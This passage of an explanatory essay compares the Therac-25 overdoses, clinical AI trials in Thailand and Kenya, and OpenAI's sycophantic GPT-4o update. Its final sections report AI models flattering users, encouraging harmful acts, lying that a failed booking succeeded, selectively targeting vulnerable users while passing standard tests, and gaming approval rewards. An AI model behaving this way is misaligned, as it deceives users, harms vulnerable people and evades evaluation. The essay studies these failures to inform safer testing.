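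Practice helped trigger the fault, because the operator typed "x" out of habit and was experienced enough to correct it quickly. A beginner who stopped to read each field would probably have taken longer than eight seconds, and the fault would not have appeared. The operator also could not have noticed that anything was wrong. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) points out that the screen showed her edited values while the machine used the old ones.

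The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on the speed of the edit. Hager needed practice before he could trigger the fault at will. He first measured about 804 rads, realised that the dose had saturated his detector too, and then established that it was above 4,000 rads. The next day an AECL engineer telephoned to say that he could not reproduce the fault. He succeeded after Hager told him to type faster, and AECL measured 25,000 rads.

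The operator had no reason to mention her typing speed, just as the factory staff had no reason to mention yellow circuit boards. Her speed mattered only because of how one programmer had coded a delay.

### What AECL told the hospitals

By then AECL had been receiving reports for ten months.

| When and where | Report | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | After a patient's burn, physicist Tim Still asked whether the electron beam could fire without being spread out | Engineers called back three days later to say it could not |
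| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A patient had burning and swelling in her hip after the operator tried five times to deliver one treatment | AECL could not reproduce the fault, blamed a switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold |
| November 1985, Marietta | The burned patient sued | No investigation |
| January 1986, Yakima, Washington | Staff wrote about a striped burn on a patient's hip | A letter ruled out both malfunction and operator error, and said there had apparently been no similar injuries |
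| March 1986, Tyler | First overdose | Engineers said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler | Second overdose | AECL reproduced the fault with Hager's help |

Hager recalled that AECL's staff also told him in March that they knew of no other overdoses. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since the company knew about at least the one in Hamilton. These reports reached the manufacturer, unlike the bad news that ERAM officials had kept from their superiors, but AECL explained to the hospitals why the reports must be mistaken.

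Nobody knows which fault caused the first three overdoses, so a proper investigation might not have uncovered the fault at Tyler. In 1985 AECL found a problem with the "cursor up" key at two clinics and believed it had fixed it, but no one can tell whether that problem was related. An investigation could still have established that the machine could deliver an overdose, which would have changed how everyone treated the next report.

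AECL also turned down remedies that did not require knowing the cause. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor to check the turntable's position. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for such a sensor, and for dose-rate malfunctions to force a complete reset. AECL did not fit the sensor, and instead of forcing a reset it reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. The sensor might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position shown on the screen. A forced reset would probably have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst.

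### Why the reports were easy to dismiss

Many of the machine's messages were the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler sheet described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. One operator involved in an overdose testified that "It was not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine". Pressing P was a reasonable habit after so many harmless stops, especially since an overdose could appear on the display as too little radiation. At Hamilton, the display had shown "no dose" each time the machine stopped.

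Patients' injuries were therefore the main evidence, and doctors could explain them in other ways. The oncologist at Marietta at first attributed the redness to the cancer or a normal reaction to treatment. After learning that their patient slept with a heating pad, staff at Yakima X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes on her hip.

Each hospital was trying to explain a single strange injury. American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and clinics learned about one another's accidents mostly through personal contacts. A shared list would have shown several similar burns from only eleven machines. AECL was best placed to compile one, but it was telling hospitals that there had been no similar injuries.

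Many operators and physicists also believed that an overdose could not happen. The operator who had grown used to malfunctions had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Yakima's physicist later wrote that staff had ruled out a machine fault because AECL claimed a 100,000-fold improvement. AECL had made this unsupported claim after the Hamilton accident, basing it on a switch failure it had never managed to reproduce, and the claim helped to keep staff from recognising the next accident, at Yakima.

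### How users got the machine changed

On 15 April 1986 AECL sent its customers a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made the company write again. The clinics formed a user group, which complained at its first meeting that its members were getting incomplete information. AECL's representative replied that the company did not wish to spread rumours. Some clinics had already added safety devices, including one at Vancouver that AECL called redundant.

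A different bug caused a second overdose at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through a routine and could not exceed 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam fired with the turntable still in the aiming position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April. This fault did not depend on the operator's skill. If the timing was random, each press had roughly one chance in 256 of coinciding with a skipped check.

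An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident, but nobody had installed them yet. In February the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise customers to stop routine use. In March, users, regulators and the company met and agreed within a day on what to change. The final plan, in July, included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software, the turntable sensor that Hamilton's consultant had wanted, readable error messages, and a full stop after any dose malfunction. Leveson and Turner fairly credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond, but by then patients had died, and the developers had considered the machine finished for more than three years.

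### The fuses in Chicago

After hearing about the bug at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. At first he could not reproduce it. He then remembered that, ever since the centre had acquired the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that the fuses blew with certain sequences of edits, and that the cause was the same bug as at Tyler.

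Beginners could therefore trigger the bug too. It was triggered at Tyler by one ordinary correction made very quickly, and in Chicago by odd corrections that an experienced operator would not make. The fault depended on the order and timing of the edits, and practice makes some sequences more likely and others less likely.

The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug blew some fuses but put no patient in danger. The circuits also hid the bug, because a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem. AECL then reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits, and its own quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so a good record on one machine does not show that it is safe on another. The Therac-20's good record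 was itself misleading, because nobody had connected the blown fuses with the software.

### Which tests could have found the fault

A typical formative test, with five to eight beginners for an hour or two each, would probably have missed the fault. The testers would have been too slow to trigger it as the Tyler operator did, and too few to try many of the Chicago students' odd corrections. Large classes of beginners over several weeks would have had a better chance of finding it.

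Even a long trial with experts could miss the fault. Tyler in effect ran one, treating more than 500 patients over two years before its first known overdose. A six-month trial could easily have found nothing and made everyone more confident. The second overdose came three weeks after the first. Two events are weak evidence, but the short gap would make sense if the risk rose as the operator got faster. In that case, the usual formula for detection probability, which assumes a fixed chance per session, would overstate the chance of finding the fault in the early months of a trial.

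In either kind of trial, observers would also have had to recognise the fault. With no patient on the table, they would have seen a familiar pause and a low dose reading, so they would have needed a separate instrument in the beam that very high doses could not overwhelm.

AECL could have found the fault with a much shorter test, in which a fast typist entered wrong values on purpose and corrected them as quickly as possible while someone measured the beam. The Wisconsin hospital did something similar when it told staff to misload its pumps. AECL's engineer reproduced the fault soon after Hager told him to hurry. But to design such a test, someone would have had to suspect that timing mattered, and apparently no one at AECL did. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours "of use". Ed Miller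 of the FDA thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

Such an error is called a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Engineers can look for one without any operator, by asking what happens if shared data changes at each possible moment. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) did this with simplified models of the Therac-25 and Therac-20. Its software tool found a race on the Therac-25 when the operator switched from electrons to X-rays, the opposite of the change at Tyler. The Therac-20 was safe in the same situation because its interlocks blocked the command to fire until the filter was in place. The tool also confirmed that adding the same block in software would remove the race. But the modellers knew about the accident and could choose what to include. An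 engineer in 1982 would have had to find the error in poorly documented assembly code. Leveson doubts that standard testing and verification techniques would have caught the known errors in such a complicated design.

AECL later hired a consultant to inspect the code, with similar results. The consultant found no faulty path in the routines that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, but could offer little assurance that they were reliable, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL responded by adding computer-independent interlocks for both functions. It could have made the same decision in 1983 without finding any bugs. Its engineers knew that a mismatch between beam and turntable could kill a patient, and that only software now prevented many such mismatches. They needed to ask what would happen if the software failed, but the safety analysis had excluded that question.

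## Clinical AI tried in working clinics in Thailand and Kenya

Google and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, each looked for faults by putting an AI system into working clinics and studying how clinicians used it while the design could still change. AECL, by contrast, learned of the Therac-25's faults from injured patients and worried hospitals.

### An eye test that often gave no result

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Google trained a system to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. Wired's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* (2020) puts its accuracy at 90%. When Google tried the system in Thailand, its own researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, while a parallel study measured accuracy on patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed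 in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers learned.

Until then, nurses had sent their photographs to an eye specialist, who usually worked elsewhere. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. Most nurses felt they could spot the disease but not judge its severity. Beede and colleagues report that the nurses hoped to learn from the new system and to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

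The system could give a result on the spot, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system also had to upload every image for analysis, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

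Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work, and it frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease in the image. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected images.

Refusing a poor image is sensible because a wrong guess could send home someone who is losing their sight. But a patient who can't make the second trip may also go untreated. A possible fallback from the old routine was to send the rejected image to the distant specialist and ask whether it was readable.

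Laboratory accuracy could not have revealed the problem. A large earlier test used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them good enough to grade. If a system refuses a fifth of images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only about 72% of all images. At that refusal rate, 15 ordinary clinic images would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that the system refused, so one morning in a typical clinic would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

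Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the system and its surroundings. A later prospective study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), found the system 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists. The system caught 91.4% of cases, and the specialists caught 84.8%. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, objects that the study left important questions about the delivery of care unanswered. One is whether an instant result makes patients more likely to attend a referral, which, given what the nurses had reported, matters at least as much as another percentage point of accuracy.

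### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda's system covered a much broader range of care. The company runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treats almost any condition. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the notes on the current visit, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

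Clinicians soon complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a summarised version, which became the most popular. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. In interviews, clinicians said that it sometimes recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs rarely did, and that it became hard to use when the network failed. Some consulted it only for difficult cases, which was a serious weakness because a clinician who is wrong but confident doesn't press the button, just as a nurse who had set the wrong concentration on the Abbott pump had no reason to ask for help.

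The early feedback on safety was reassuring. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team also audited 100 early cases and judged none of the answers unsafe.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable review. A panel of doctors practising in Kenya examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The model also misread some local notes. It took "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", for female genital circumcision, and it treated a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

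Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews, because if 7.8% of answers were harmful, an audit of 99 usable cases would find none only about once in 3,000 tries. The reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of answer, since the panel looked only at the longest version of the advice. Judgements of harm also varied within the panel, where one evaluator accounted for 10 of the 37 concerns rated as major.

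Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians appeared to adopt 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Some of this gap may come from how the team counted adoption. When they rechecked the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician who changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice. The team found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

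### Warnings that appear unasked

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and checks the notes whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but does not have to change the decision.

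Much of this design came from testing. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but Korom and colleagues explain that by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it uncomfortable to take it back. The first version also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Acknowledging one red warning made the software check the next, unfinished part of the notes, which could set off a series of pointless pop-ups.

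Penda also had to decide how serious a gap in the notes should be to turn a warning red. In early tests, incomplete medical histories set off too many red warnings. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the clinicians' work more than Penda thought practical, so it relaxed the threshold. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because slower reasoning models, though they might have handled difficult cases better, would have answered too late to be useful.

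Some problems appeared only after launch. Staff who shadowed clinicians at every clinic saw that warnings were arriving late, because the software was now sending many more requests to the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Surveys and online discussions with clinicians helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had collected the medicine, so it changed their routine and coached them to write their notes during the visit.

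### When clinicians ignored the warnings

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. It ran in "shadow mode" for the other half, recording the warnings without showing them. The first month was an introduction period, with initial training but no campaign to increase use. Active support began on 1 March. Korom and colleagues report 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits, although the two groups' visits add up to 39,579.

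Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red warning. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who were shown the warnings and for those who weren't, so showing them had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the warnings, judged them generally sound and worked to persuade clinicians to act on them. Colleagues acted as champions and coaches, and managers showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

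Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since Penda had also made the software faster. A clinician can also clear a warning by adding a few words to the notes without treating the patient any differently. But the warnings did reflect some real problems. Independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, compared with 21% of those where it ended green. Error rates in the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour.

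OpenAI selected these 108 doctors, who rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are approximate and are derived from the reductions Korom and colleagues published.

| Type of error | Rate without the tool, March–April | Rate with the tool, March–April | Relative reduction, March–April | Relative reduction, introduction period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
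| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The benefit of active support is less certain than it appears from the last two columns. For treatment errors, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, ranging from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction in the introduction period and from a 7% to an 18% reduction afterwards. For tests, the estimated reduction was smaller after the introduction period.

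The doctors also judged records rather than patients. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and a fuller note can make the same treatment look better. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Staff also reported 12 safety incidents, including two deaths. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool during the introduction period. AI Consult generated several red warnings to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings were not yet reliably visible and the software did not record acknowledgements. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the group without the tool, who died after shadow mode had recorded warnings that nobody could see. The reviewers judged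 both deaths potentially preventable and found no incident in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Without AI Consult, there would have been no warning about the infant at all, but Penda could have checked that red warnings appeared on the screen before any clinician began to rely on them.

### Patients' outcomes

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. Patient satisfaction is also weak evidence of good care, because patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the treatment they came for.

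*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, summer 2026) reports a later randomised trial that examined outcomes more closely. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at all 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan-registered family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult.

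Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured AI Consult, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

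Some clinicians believe AI Consult helped particular patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits it with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases may be too rare to affect the results of a trial this size. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also tested GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and far more capable models are now available.

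### Software, workflow or persuasion

The model itself made some of the mistakes in Kenya, such as misreading abbreviations and suggesting drugs that clinicians couldn't get. Penda tried to reduce these mistakes by adding Kenyan guidelines and local details to the model's instructions. In Thailand, the system graded good images well, and the problems came from poor light, slow connections and what happened to patients after the system refused an image.

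The right threshold depends on both the model and the workplace. Google had to decide how poor an image its system would accept, and Penda had to decide how serious an omission would trigger a red warning. Developers can use stored images or old records to estimate the medical risk of a lenient setting, but they are less likely to foresee how a strict one would burden a nurse with a queue or a patient without a car.

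Penda could adjust its threshold by rewriting the model's instructions. Lowering Google's threshold would have required more checking, because it would have admitted images unlike those used in training, and accuracy would have had to be measured again. Better lighting would have avoided that, but every clinic with poor light would have needed changes.

Penda's response to the ignored warnings is harder to assess. AECL had also told its operators they were mistaken, and AECL was wrong. Penda at least examined the warnings first, and the later trial mostly supports its judgement. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Many of those clinicians must have followed part of the advice, since only 23% ignored it altogether.

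But the panel thought the other 28% of responses were justified. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. A falling left-in-red rate could hide such a case, because the clinician might clear the warning by following it against their own judgment. Penda had good reason to coach its clinicians, but it also needed to keep asking why they refused to follow warnings.

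Developers were closely involved in most of this research. Google employees studied Google's system, though they published unflattering results. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for Penda. The later trial was more independent, because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no role in the research. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, and two authors held Penda stock options. Penda also has better equipment and digital records than most Kenyan clinics, so the tool may work less smoothly elsewhere.

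Penda used shadow mode mainly to compare the two groups, but it could also have served as an extra stage before launch. Running the tool silently for every clinician for a few weeks would probably have revealed the slow responses under full load, and perhaps the habit of writing notes after the patient had left. It would not have revealed that red warnings sometimes failed to appear, because shadow mode displays none.

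## GPT-4o's sycophantic update: testers' doubts, good ratings and a rollback

Penda's clinicians liked nearly all the AI answers they rated, very probably including some that were harmful. OpenAI relied on ratings much more heavily for an April 2025 update of ChatGPT. It trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then released it largely because users in a trial had liked it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update.

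The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who asks a chatbot's opinion when about to do something dangerous may badly need an objection, but a sycophantic model agrees, and the person is probably pleased with the answer. OpenAI's rules already forbade this. Fortune pointed out at the time that the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them".

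### From Thursday to Tuesday

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had been releasing a major update to it every two or three months. The company began releasing this update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem but didn't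 remove it. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman posted that free users were fully back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

The whole episode took less than a week because OpenAI ran the software centrally and still had an older version to fall back on.

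### Four checks before release

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways, and only the staff who talked to the model at length had doubts.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
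| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it and came back more often |

None of the scored checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations focused mostly on deliberate misuse, which doesn't include a lonely person seeking approval. The gap astonished some outside experts because Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

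Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI said that sycophancy was not an explicit part of its hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found this version too inclined to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had a specific warning about it.

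OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. By then, the company also treated the share of people who returned daily or weekly as an important measure, and this version did well on it.

Wrongly releasing the update risked much more harm than wrongly delaying it. A fortnight's delay would have left people with the version they already had, whereas releasing a bad update exposed hundreds of millions of them to it. Testers' impressions can mislead, since a few employees who dislike a new tone may simply have different tastes from the public, and controllers disliked plenty about STARS because it differed from ARTS. But the programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to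 trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

### What an A/B test can say about safety

An A/B test gives one randomly chosen group of users the new version and another group the old one, then compares the totals. Because the groups are chosen at random, if the first group clicks thumbs-up more often, the new version is very probably the reason. The test provides evidence about safety only if it measures unsafe behavior.

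Counting rare harm takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 harmful replies in 100,000, a developer needs about 2.4 million replies in each group. ChatGPT could easily supply that many, but a person or an automated grader would have to recognise the harmful ones.

Totals also make it hard to see the people most at risk. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. Even a small A/B test may therefore have included someone whom a flattering chatbot could seriously harm, and that person would have counted as a satisfied user if they enjoyed the conversation.

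### Thumbs as a reward

Using user feedback as a reward during training probably helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, but users' free-form complaints exposed the problem within days of the update's release.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

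An invented example shows how a modest addition can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 7, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. With 10% of the weight on thumbs, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. With 30%, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1. The two tie at 20%, and any higher weight on thumbs favors the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores both answers the same way.

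It is uncertain how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the update's sycophancy. OpenAI publicly called its explanation an early assessment and also mentioned fresher data and changes to memory. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company concluded more firmly in private that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update trained with and without those ratings, which would settle the question.

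GPT-4o's training also drew on user preferences other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes an earlier method that used people's choices between two answers, a choice that ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. According to passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes from the article, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, and engineers kept using them because the model was so popular.

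### Experiments on models trained to please

Six months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown what can happen when ratings alone guide training. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the team trained the model towards the answers these users liked and away from those they disliked.

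Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations it began agreeing with even the most extreme opinions.

In the most worrying version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to help. Filtering out bad conversations worked better but sometimes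 backfired. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead nudged people to give up on the trip.

The users were simulated and rewarded bad advice because the researchers had told them to, so the experiment shows that models trained this way can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many exist. The models were also small by today's standards, though the team got similar results with several others, the largest about three times the size of the first.

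Meta tried a milder form of the same training on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would attach a heart to a reply. They then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per group.

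| | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart when saying goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply to a confused user. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give them hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot trained to win approval. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or harm to users, so their trial confirms that models learn to get more clicks from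 real people but doesn't show whether they learn to manipulate them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether real people reward harmful answers. The team, which included Anthropic employees, used automated classifiers to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort someone's view of reality, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. All these groups had a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

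When the text suggested that harm had already happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average. Someone who still holds a false belief can't mark an answer down for it. People who had sent a message or made a judgement that wasn't really theirs often expressed regret, and their ratings were well below average.

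This study is limited because its classifiers make mistakes, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that a standard Anthropic reward model, trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers on 360 prompts written to provoke them. Including other goals seems to weaken the effect of training on user approval, though it didn't reverse that effect on those prompts.

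### What the complaints missed

OpenAI heard about the problem so soon because the most vocal users disliked being flattered. Users who believed the flattery had little reason to complain.

In March, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who praised ChatGPT, saying it understood them as no one ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

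The rollback did not solve this deeper problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which Altman himself included among the updates that were too sycophantic. An older version would have been safer in this respect, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Withdrawing the April update largely resolved the complaints, which had been about that update.

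The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and an update that lasted a few days can't account for most of them. But some of these people came back every day for hours at a time, and the company would have counted that use as success in its figures.

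### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release.

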